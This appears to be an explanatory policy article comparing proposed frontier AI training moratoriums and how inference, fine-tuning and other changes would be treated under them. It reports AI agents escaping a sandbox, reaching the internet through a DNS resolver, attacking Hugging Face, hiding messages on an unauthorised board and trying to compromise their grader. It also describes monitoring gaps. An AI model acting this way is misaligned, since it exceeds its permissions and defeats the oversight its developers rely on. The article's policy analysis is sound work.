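# Permitted activities and exemptions under a frontier AI training moratorium

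## What a training moratorium forbids and how an activity can remain lawful

A training moratorium is a binding rule that forbids training artificial intelligence (AI) models above a stated scale or capability. It usually applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, such as the models behind ChatGPT or Claude. As of early December 2026, no such rule is in force, but several people have drafted one. The drafts differ considerably in what they permit. Some would let companies keep running their existing models, while at least one would prohibit even that.

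### How a frontier model comes into being

A modern AI model is a neural network, a fixed layout of simple calculations whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. A training program feeds data to the network, measures the error in its output, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. The program repeats these steps an enormous number of times.

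Training happens in stages. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, the model learns from a broad body of data, mostly by predicting the next piece of a text. The resulting model contains a great deal of information but is awkward to use, because it tends to continue a question instead of answering it. Post-training then changes the weights further. Developers may fine-tune the model on examples of the answers they want, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the training program makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely.

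Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs, which doesn't change its weights. The weights are a file, so anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without its developer's help.

The common measure for these rules is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Compute is a proxy for the model's capabilities, which are the actual concern. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, write that they would prefer to limit models by capability, but that no one can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it. Developers can, however, estimate compute in advance. Frontier training also needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can look for.

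The relationship between training compute and the capability it stands in for changes over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year as training methods improve. At that rate, the compute needed falls tenfold in about two years, and a fixed FLOP limit permits steadily stronger models.

### Where the main proposals put the line

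The first proposal to reach a wide public was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with 31,810 signatures. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. The letter does not define "more powerful" or give a numerical threshold. The signatories did not want to pause AI development in general, and they asked developers to work on making existing systems more accurate, safe and interpretable. Much of that work is post-training, which a later draft would cap. The laboratories continued training, and The Guardian (2023) reported six months later that the letter had failed to secure a pause.

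Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, replaced the comparison with a number. His draft treaty sets a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP, above which states must prohibit "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use". Banning possession and use goes much further than banning training. A company that had trained a model of 3×10^24 FLOP before the treaty would have to stop running it, and arguably delete it. Miotti's summary of the article mentions only development. Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, developers and users must show that they follow appropriate safeguards. The draft counts only 32-bit operations, but developers now do much of their training in shorter number formats, so a literal reading would leave most of such a run out of the count.

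The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, returned to a verbal definition of what is forbidden. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which the accompanying text describes as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition has no fixed term and would last until there is broad scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, stressed that this was a call for a ban and no longer for a temporary pause. The Future of Life Institute has counted 134,015 signatures.

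The accompanying text also describes "tools" as a possible source of health and prosperity. Nearly everything therefore stays outside this prohibition, at least until someone has to decide whether a given training run is a step towards superintelligence or just a better tool, and the statement gives no guidance on how to decide.

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, present their November 2025 draft as a picture of what the statement's prohibition could look like in practice. It is the most detailed of the four texts. The training limits are these:

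- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without approval or oversight.
- From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, a developer must report the run beforehand, obtain approval and accept monitoring.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal.
- Post-training has a lower ceiling of its own, 10^23 FLOP.

The overview in the body of the paper omits the last of these, but the treaty articles include it and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement confirms it. The articles also count any training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training, whatever the developer calls it. Without that clause, a company could take a 2025 model, resume pre-training, and claim the higher limit. Scher and colleagues explain the ceiling as a response to models already in circulation. By their count, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many with public weights. They think it isn't feasible to prevent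 people from using these models, but it is feasible to prevent large modifications. The wording of the article is broader than this purpose, since it also caps the post-training of new models. The cap applies to each run separately, with no rule for adding up several smaller runs on the same model.

According to MIRI, GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so the 10^24 threshold is less than a tenth of GPT-4's training compute. The 2023 letter took GPT-4 as its upper bound. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the threshold low, partly as a buffer against better training methods, and their draft also restricts research into such methods.

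A FLOP limit is hard to enforce if nobody can monitor the chips, so the draft also limits hardware. It measures this limit in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a monitored facility, a data centre whose chips and their use are open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university laboratory might own. Scher and colleagues chose the threshold by calculating how long forbidden training would take on a cluster of that size. With 8-bit arithmetic and at half their theoretical speed, 16 H100s need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

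On the same assumptions, a small, lawful, uninspected cluster could reach the post-training ceiling of 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, although the largest models would strain the memory of so few chips. Scher and colleagues do not give this figure. The draft forbids using small clusters this way, but its main physical safeguard works much better against training a new model from scratch than against modifying an existing one. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the cluster-size threshold may have to come down, perhaps to 8 H100-equivalents. They also warn that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may already be quite hard to find.

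The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council that acts by consensus. A technical body under the council would track chips, review training runs and propose changes to the limits.

### What is in force at the end of 2026

The moratorium is still only a proposal and binds no one. More than 60 civil society organisations and experts have called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. The closest thing to a halt so far has been voluntary action by companies. On 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic, which he heads, had delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment first. UA.News, in *A six-week pause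 and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), adds that smaller-scale research continues at the company and that Amodei wants federal legislation on testing and auditing.

That is a pause, meaning a voluntary halt. Anthropic decided which stage of training to delay and can decide when to resume, so it hardly needs exemptions. Amodei does not want a binding halt either. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes him as calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international deal. He links to the MIRI draft as one candidate.

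### Three routes to lawfulness

Under any of these texts, an activity can stay lawful for three quite different reasons.

An activity may remain lawful through a **scope exclusion**, which means that the definition of the prohibited act does not cover it. The MIRI draft defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters. Answering a user's question with a finished model does not optimise its parameters, so inference falls outside the ban.

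An activity may be lawful under a **threshold allowance**, which permits a prohibited kind of activity below a set limit. For example, a student who trains a small language model with 10^21 FLOP is training under the MIRI definition, but the training is allowed because it uses less than 10^22 FLOP.

An activity can also be lawful under an **exemption**, which permits something the prohibition would otherwise forbid. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body can authorise some training runs above 10^24 FLOP, for instance for medical technology, that would otherwise be violations.

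Different texts can treat the same piece of work differently. The table shows this for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with public weights that Scher and colleagues put at 3×10^24 FLOP, and for three other pieces of work. For Miotti, the table counts operations in any number format.

| Activity | 2023 letter | Miotti's treaty | 2025 statement | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running DeepSeek-V3 | Untouched | Forbidden | Untouched | Lawful; large clusters under inspection |
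| Fine-tuning it with 2×10^23 FLOP | Untouched, unless the result beats GPT-4 | Forbidden | Untouched | Forbidden |
| Training a new medical model with 5×10^23 FLOP | Untouched, unless it beats GPT-4 | Lawful if the developer shows safeguards | Untouched | Lawful with prior approval |
| Training a small model with 5×10^21 FLOP | Untouched | Lawful if the developer shows safeguards | Untouched | Lawful |

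The route by which an activity is lawful determines who has to prove what. If the activity is out of scope, its operator needs no permission, and an accuser has to show that the definition covers it. An operator relying on a threshold allowance also needs no permission, but lawfulness depends on an accurate count of operations. The MIRI draft uses either the number of operations in the format the developer used or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher, so that changing the number format does not make a run look smaller. For an exemption, the applicant has to disclose the plan and persuade someone to approve it, and an unclear case is refused.

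The routes also differ in how long they can be relied on. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change a FLOP threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the Executive Council must approve the change for it to last beyond thirty days. A laboratory that planned its work just under the old threshold could therefore end up above the new one. Changing a definition to cover inference would be a much larger step and would probably require renegotiation.

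Some provisions fit one category on paper but work more like another. For developers, the MIRI band between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP works much more like an exemption than a threshold allowance, because even though these runs are below the ceiling, training may not begin without written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, had the same numbers but let the developer go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days, unless the agency had given notice that it needed longer.

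Someone whose activity falls outside a moratorium's scope may still have to prove that to inspectors. The MIRI draft presumes that unauthorised development above its limits aims at superintelligence, so an accuser need not prove intent. Its rule on chips matters more to ordinary users. A company running a 2025 model in a large data centre needs no permission for the inference itself, but it must switch off the chips if the technical body concludes that it cannot verify what they are doing.

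## Continuing to run models that already exist

Three of the four texts compared above would let companies keep running the models they have already trained. Scher and colleagues describe their version as a balance of costs and benefits, which stops large training runs but preserves the safe use of existing models. The case for this permission rests on four premises:

1. The weights already exist, so a ban on running them would not undo their creation.
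2. Developers and users largely know what these models can do.
3. People and businesses depend on them.
4. Running a model does not create a stronger one.

If all four hold, switching the models off would sacrifice a great deal for little gain in safety. The fourth is the weakest, but it matters most because the point of a moratorium is to stop AI from becoming more capable.

### Existing weights, known abilities and dependent users

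The first premise is true, but it strongly supports the conclusion only for models with public weights, which anyone may have copied. If only the developer has a model's weights, a government can order the developer to stop running it.

Running the models also means keeping the chips, which Scher and colleagues raise as an objection to their own draft agreement. A country that decided to break the agreement could switch its data centres from serving users to training a forbidden model, and its breakout time (the time needed to complete that training) might be short. If the coalition had instead decommissioned the chips and the factories that supply them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter breakout time because they are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the agreement would be enough.

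The second premise fits older products best, because many people have already tried them on many tasks. It fits new models poorly. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) points out that a test measures behaviour only in the situations its designers chose. More than once in 2026, OpenAI learned what its models could do only after they had done it. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company has reviewed its models' activity since July and has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, which are models that work through a task by themselves using tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. The incidents OpenAI has described mostly involved agents under test, so they are better evidence about new internal models than about the public version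 of ChatGPT.

Dependence on existing models makes it more disruptive to stop running them, but has no bearing on how dangerous it is to continue. Dependence also tends to grow, so a government that permits deployment now, intending to withdraw permission if something goes wrong, will probably find that harder each year.

### How a fixed model gains ability

The fourth premise is literally correct, because inference does not change the weights. But a model can still achieve more after training ends if it runs for longer, has better tools or works with more copies of itself.

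Longer reasoning is the simplest case. A language model produces its output piece by piece, and each new piece depends on what it has already written. If the developer lets it write out pages of working before it answers, it can split a problem into steps, notice a mistake and try another approach. The developer can also run the same problem many times and keep the best result. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time would then have about a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 300 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes, and somebody has to recognise the correct answer. For a mathematical proof or a break-in to a computer, a program can often do that.

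A limit on training compute does not count the computation used to run existing models. Scher and colleagues see early signs of this problem in OpenAI's o-series, which began the practice of spending much more computation on each answer. They warn that a new method for making better use of inference could arrive suddenly and would pose a major risk to their proposed agreement.

Limits based on capability can have a similar gap. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories agree on a common ceiling until they can monitor their models better. One measure he suggested is perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that improvements made after pre-training can make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured at that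 stage. Pachocki therefore wants to combine several measures.

Tools extend a model's reach, sometimes in ways nobody intended. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent was trying to identify the author of a blog post from a few biographical clues. It had an offline copy of the web and was supposed to have no live internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that when the agent's search tool returned nothing useful, it tried other search engines without success. It guessed that the question came from a public benchmark, downloaded the benchmark's data from the offline copy and searched it for the answer. Then it found that the DNS resolver, the service that translates website names into numerical addresses, could still reach the internet, and it used the resolver to pass questions to a public chatbot. The first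 queries failed. The agent increased its waiting time from 6 to 19 seconds, received a correct answer to a test question about the capital of France, and sent 18 more questions.

This happened during reinforcement learning, but each attempt at a task is inference, and the weights normally stay fixed during it. Within one attempt, the agent gained a second AI model as a tool through persistence and a gap in the filtering.

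### Many agents at once: the Hugging Face incident

The clearest case of inference causing harm at scale came in July 2026. OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents on a task set called ExploitGym, in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, the agents escaped, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's infrastructure, which hosts AI models and data. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to compromise the system that was grading them. Exame reports that METR, an evaluation organisation, put the number of attackers at about 700. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents also broke into four other services, which OpenAI has not named. OpenAI discovered the swarm on 20 July and shut it down.

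The evaluation ran models, which is inference, so a ban on training alone would have allowed it, although an early enough ban would have prevented OpenAI from creating the main model involved. About 95% of the agents ran an internal research model and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Those shares cover all 1,200 agents, not just the attackers, so they don't establish whether Sol would have behaved this way by itself. The incident is therefore stronger evidence against running new, unreleased models freely than against leaving established products online.

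Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he thinks that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same disposition could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei heads a competing company and gives no calculation for this forecast. Still, once a sufficiently capable model exists, such an attack would need no further training, so a moratorium that began after that point would come too late to prevent it.

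### AI research done through inference

A lawful model can also undermine a moratorium by helping to design better training methods. OpenAI gives a small example from an internal evaluation on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The learning rate sets how far each training step shifts the weights, and developers usually reduce it towards the end of a run. OpenAI's model devised a new schedule, which it called PowerCool, for that reduction, and the result improved significantly.

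This work produced a formula that anyone can copy into another training program. Methods that help small models don't always help large ones, so PowerCool may do little for frontier models. Still, the case shows how the loop could work under a moratorium. The model produces the idea by inference, which is lawful, and tests it on a run so small that it almost certainly needs no approval under the MIRI draft.

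The draft restricts research into better training methods, whether people or AI models carry it out, but Scher and colleagues plan to enforce the restriction largely by watching people. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to interview and for whistleblower programmes to cover. Monitoring this group would be less effective if people without the skills could get the ideas from a model. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs use only approved methods, which would catch a new algorithm in a monitored facility but not on a small private cluster.

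The evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research is mixed. Amodei says AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is getting better at building the next generation. METR found in November that Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Pachocki, by contrast, attributes OpenAI's acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing capacity, and less to automation, though he thinks AI may help find improvements to pre-training as early as 2027.

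Both accounts could be true if automation has gone further at Anthropic, or if each man is describing a different part of the work. Neither account supports the claim that AI research now runs by itself. Amodei said on 30 November that models can't yet create their successors without human involvement and understanding.

Even a doubling in the pace of progress would matter for enforcement. Scher and colleagues point out that if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the largest cluster that can safely go uninspected shrinks at the same rate. A limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about two after two years, or after one year if AI help doubled the pace. Such a doubling is close to a worst case, because METR's figure comes from a company that was free to test ideas on large runs, which a moratorium would prevent.

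Scher and colleagues' draft concentrates on training. They say this approach stops working once a model exists that could cause catastrophic harm through inference or substantially automate AI development. Governments must then control inference as well as training, which they say would require more invasive controls. They wrote this in late 2025 and expected the draft to suffice if governments adopted it soon.

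A year later, neither part of the condition is clearly met, but both are much closer. In August 2026, OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the most severe in its safety framework. A near doubling of research speed is a large effect, even if it falls short of substantial automation. A moratorium starting from 2026 models could no longer rest on the original draft's assumption that all existing models are safe to run without restriction.

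### What OpenAI's pauses stopped

OpenAI's two pauses are the best available example of controls that cover inference. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the first, which followed the Hugging Face incident. Work on customer-facing products continued, according to Fortune. In the second, OpenAI decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as quoted in Business Standard. ChatGPT and the public API stayed online, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报.

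| Activity | First pause, from July | Second pause, from 20 September |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Two-week halt for the latest models intended for deployment; the largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August | Halt for the most capable models, until 1 October |
| Internal inference | Halt in research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access; OpenAI then cleared workloads one by one | Halt for the most capable models, at least where they used tools, until 1 October |
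| Evaluations | Smaller ones continued; many Astra workloads waited for stricter security | Halt for the most capable models |
| Customer products | Continued | Continued |

OpenAI's accounts of its second pause differ on how much inference stopped. According to the technical report, the company halted inference only for runs with tools, but Micah Carroll, who leads its preparedness work on self-improving AI, wrote in a post that all inference for the most capable models had stopped (quoted in Kahn 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). Both statements evidently concern use inside the company, since customers could still run agents on the released models.

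OpenAI ended the second pause on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, when it resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference. It announced this on 23 October. In the meantime, it had sent teams of its own agents to attack its research environments. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune, these agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which the company then repaired.

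Nobody outside OpenAI had to agree that its repairs were sufficient. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported that their review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

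The pauses also produced some of the few figures on what it takes to monitor a powerful model while it runs. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring system uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference it monitors. Under rules announced in August, staff who receive a highest-priority alert must halt the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 20 September the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have. Staff were unsure whether to stop it, and did so about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

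As a narrower control, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones, UNN reports, although Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. The rule restricts one use of inference and leaves the others alone. A moratorium could make that restriction permanent and still let people use the same model for translation or medical questions. Telling the uses apart would be difficult, because a request to speed up a training program can look like any other programming task.

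### Models at the cut-off date

A moratorium that permits "existing" models has to define that term, because models go through several stages before public release and will be at different stages when the rule takes effect.

The four premises are strongest for a released model, but the release date still matters. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for professional use on 17 November 2026, so a moratorium that began in early December would cover them after less than a month of public use. Drafters could automatically permit only models that have been in public use for some minimum period and require a review for the rest.

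Most of the argument for letting existing models keep running doesn't apply to a **finished but unreleased model**, because no customers depend on it and outsiders know little about what it can do. Such models are also the most likely to do useful AI research. Exame reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios their companies' next models surpass every released system in mathematics, science and AI research but have been harder to control in internal tests. OpenAI has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to have more time to meet its safety criteria. A moratorium that covers only training would still let the company run or release the model, because its training is done.

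Keeping such a model inside the laboratory would avoid public misuse and preserve some of the benefits. A mathematician used a research version of Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the communities around the proof-checking software Lean say they have verified. But Anthropic says that keeping a model in-house does not eliminate the risks, and the Hugging Face attack began inside a laboratory. Automatic permission would also reward any company that rushed to finish a training run before the deadline. An unreleased model should therefore need specific approval for internal use as well as for release.

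A **half-trained model** is stored as a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training. The MIRI draft's cap on post-training would apply to the rest of the run. For a model that had already used 10^25 FLOP, the cap allows only another 1%, which effectively ends the run. But the checkpoint would still be usable, and it would shorten breakout time. A developer that stopped 90% of the way through a run would have only a tenth of the computation left if it later decided to cheat. Deleting the checkpoint, or storing it where the developer can't reach it alone, would remove that advantage. Companies sometimes abandon such runs voluntarily. OpenAI said it would not resume training the model involved in the September incident and would instead start a new run, which a moratorium would prohibit.

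Governments have the least choice about **open-weight models**. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B were trained with about 4×10^24 and 5×10^24 FLOP, which is above the MIRI draft's training ceiling, and anyone can download them. Either one can run on a cluster too small to be inspected under the draft. Governments could order large data centres to stop serving these models, but they could not retrieve the copies, and users who ignored the order would be hard to find. A ban on running existing models would therefore work mainly against closed models, which are more capable and which their developers can still switch off.

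## Where inference ends and training begins

If companies may keep running their existing models, the moratorium has to define how much a model can change and still count as existing. Companies constantly change their products to close security holes, add recent news or adapt a model to a customer's work, and many of these changes involve training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Union's Joint Research Centre, describes the boundary between training and deployment as "rapidly dissolving".

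### Three possible tests

The simplest test is whether the weights change. The MIRI definition is close to this, describing a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters. Scher and colleagues include "gradient-based or other search/learning methods" and name fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as examples. But a developer can also change weights without optimising them. Rounding the weights to fewer digits lets a model run on cheaper chips and usually makes it slightly less capable. Averaging the weights of two models takes almost no computation and can produce a better model than either. A test based only on whether weights change would forbid both, while the MIRI definition arguably covers neither. The test also has to cover adapters, which are small files of extra trained weights that a developer attaches to a model without changing the original ones.

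A compute test counts the operations a change to a model takes, which a developer can estimate beforehand. It works less well for modifying a finished model than for training a new one. According to Erben and colleagues, pre-training compute correlates strongly with how well a model predicts text, but post-training can substantially improve particular abilities with comparatively little compute. Compute also doesn't reliably predict performance on any single task.

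A capability test addresses the actual concern, which is what the model can do. California's legislators drafted a very broad version for SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill defined a "post-training modification" as changing a model's capabilities "by any means", including access to tools or data. In a moratorium, that wording could prohibit connecting a permitted model to a new database.

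The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret the EU's AI Act. Under these guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's legal duties only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Because that is hard to establish, the Commission offers an indicative threshold, which is met when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

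*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden et al., 2025) discusses measuring the change directly, by comparing a model's capabilities or its individual answers before and after modification. Under a moratorium, this measurement would come too late to prevent a violation, because the developer would have to create the forbidden model before anyone could measure the change.

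### Counting the operations

Language models process text as tokens, pieces roughly the size of a short word. For each token, the model does one multiplication and one addition per weight it uses, so a model with *N* active parameters needs about 2*N* FLOP per token. Active parameters are the weights used for a given token, which in many large models are only some of the total.

Training adds a backward pass, which works out how much each weight contributed to the error. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks training compute, puts the cost of the backward pass at twice that of the forward pass, so training takes about 6*N* FLOP per token. For *D* tokens:

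- training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*
- inference compute ≈ 2 × *N* × *D*

A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 6×10^11 FLOP for each token it trains on and 2×10^11 for each token it generates. With 10^24 FLOP, it can train on about 1.7 trillion tokens or generate about 5 trillion. The MIRI draft caps post-training at 10^23 FLOP, enough to train on about 170 billion tokens, and lets anyone use up to 10^22 FLOP without approval, enough for about 17 billion.

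These formulas omit computation that grows with the length of the text the model is processing, which can matter for long documents or long reasoning. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the reported figure. That margin is reasonable for a disclosure rule but loose for a prohibition, since a developer could honestly report 8×10^23 FLOP and have used 1.04×10^24.

### Seven common changes

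The table applies the three tests to a model with 100 billion active parameters. The token counts are illustrative.

| Change | Do weights change? | Compute (FLOP) | Does capability rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security fix, 100 million tokens | Yes, unless a separate filter does the job | 6×10^19 | Usually not |
| Knowledge refresh, 10 billion tokens | Yes, unless the model looks facts up | 6×10^21 | Slightly |
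| Fine-tuning for a hospital, 1 billion tokens | Yes | 6×10^20 | Yes, in one field |
| Distillation into an 8-billion-parameter model, 100 billion tokens | Only in the small model | 4.8×10^21 for training, 2×10^22 for generating the text | Yes, in the small model |
| Synthetic data, 100 billion tokens | No | 2×10^22 | Not until someone trains on it |
| Reinforcement learning on 10 billion tokens | Yes, between batches of attempts | 8×10^21 or more | Yes |
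| Persistent memory | No | Inference only | Possibly |

Suppose users discover a phrasing that gets a model to explain how to break into a bank's computers. The developer can fine-tune the model to refuse or place a filter in front of it. A strict weights test would forbid the fine-tuning, although it makes the model safer. The filter may itself be a small trained model. Under the counting principles in the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, two models that were never trained together count separately, so the filter would count for very little.

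To refresh a model's knowledge, a developer can train it on recent text or connect it to a search engine instead. Search does not change the weights, but it may well add more to what the model can do than the training would.

The hospital's fine-tuning fails a strict weights test because it changes the weights, and a strict capability test because the model gets better at tasks such as writing discharge letters. Only the compute test clearly permits it, since 16 such projects would fit under 10^22 FLOP. A capability test would permit it only if the test were limited to dangerous or general abilities, and someone would have to list those abilities.

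Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one. In the table's example, whether the project is allowed depends on which compute is counted. Training the small model takes 4.8×10^21 FLOP, which needs no approval under the MIRI thresholds. Adding the compute used to generate the larger model's text brings the total to about 2.5×10^22 FLOP, which does need approval. Adding the larger model's own training, say 10^25 FLOP, would make the project illegal. The Commission counts the compute used to generate the text if the text is not public, but does not count the larger model's training.

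That middle course probably understates what distillation achieves. The small model inherits some of the results of a far larger training run, so it can be more capable than its own training compute would suggest. It doesn't advance the frontier, but it can run on a cluster too small for inspection.

Generating synthetic data is only inference until someone trains on the result. The MIRI draft nonetheless lists data generation among the "methods used to create frontier models", a category that excludes prompting because prompting leaves the parameters unchanged. The Commission would count the generation of non-public data once a developer trains on it, but not the generation of public data, which may be indistinguishable from other public text.

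An agent with persistent memory writes notes to a file and reads them in later sessions. After a year it could be much better at a company's work without any change to its weights. The notes enter the model as part of its prompt, so the MIRI definition excludes them. Miotti acknowledges in his draft treaty that new prompting techniques can reduce the compute needed for a dangerous system, but his remedy is to review the threshold at least once a year. Only a capability test covers memory directly, and applying one would mean supervising how people use models as well as how developers train them. Later training the model on the notes would count as training under any of the definitions.

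### Why reinforcement learning is both

Reinforcement learning alternates between inference, in which the model generates attempts at a task (called rollouts), and updates to the weights. The whole process is almost certainly training, but much of its computation can be inference.

Suppose the model generates *k* rollout tokens for each token it trains on once. Generation costs 2*kN* FLOP and training costs 6*N*, so generation's share of the total is

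2*kN* / (2*kN* + 6*N*) = *k* / (*k* + 3).

If the developer trains once on everything the model generates, *k* is 1 and generation takes 25% of the compute. If the model makes eight attempts of equal length at each problem and the developer trains only on the best, *k* is 8 and generation takes 73%. Generation and training use equal compute at *k* = 3. Training several times on the same rollouts reduces generation's share.

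The calculation assumes that one model does both jobs, that scoring takes no compute and that the extra compute for long texts is negligible. In practice, a second model often does the scoring, and the agent also has to process its instructions and tool output, both of which add inference. The formula counts operations, not time. Generation may take a larger share of the running time than of the operations, because the model produces each rollout one token at a time, which usually uses a chip less efficiently than training does.

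Erben and colleagues noted in 2025 that DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models to have shared detailed information about its training methods or compute allocation. They cite an estimate that post-training took about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on its V3 model. Scher and colleagues put the total at about 4×10^24 FLOP, so post-training would have used roughly 8×10^23 FLOP, eight times the MIRI ceiling for post-training.

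The estimate doesn't separate rollouts from weight updates, so it gives no value for *k*. Even if all of R1's post-training had been reinforcement learning with *k* = 8, the updates alone would have taken about 2.2×10^23 FLOP, more than twice the ceiling. They would fit under the ceiling only if *k* were at least 21. R1 is a single case from early 2025, and reinforcement learning may take a larger share now.

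Even a complete record of the inference would not always show its purpose. The same attempt at a mathematics problem is an evaluation if the score is reported, and part of training if the score is used to update the model's weights. The Commission excludes evaluations from its count because they are purely diagnostic. That exclusion makes sense in a moratorium only if the developer never trains on the results, which is a problem for both inspectors and drafters.

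### What counts towards the limit

A developer also needs to know which operations to add together. The table applies four possible rules for this to DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with about 3×10^24 FLOP, under a moratorium with a general ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. The weekly update in the table uses 5×10^21 FLOP.

| Accounting rule | Permits | Forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Add all later training to the original total | No further training | Even a small security fix |
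| Limit each post-training run to 10^23 FLOP | Weekly updates indefinitely | Post-training on R1's scale in one run |
| Limit modifications to a third of the original compute | Post-training on R1's scale | Modifications above 10^24 FLOP |
| Limit all post-training of the model to 10^23 FLOP in total | 20 weekly updates | The 21st update |

California's SB 53, a transparency law signed in September 2025, counts training compute cumulatively. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that the law's threshold of 10^26 operations includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the same cumulative count. Crossing the threshold in California brings legal duties, but the same rule in a moratorium would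 bar further training of every model already above it, including models that need repairs. A separate allowance for post-training is therefore much more workable.

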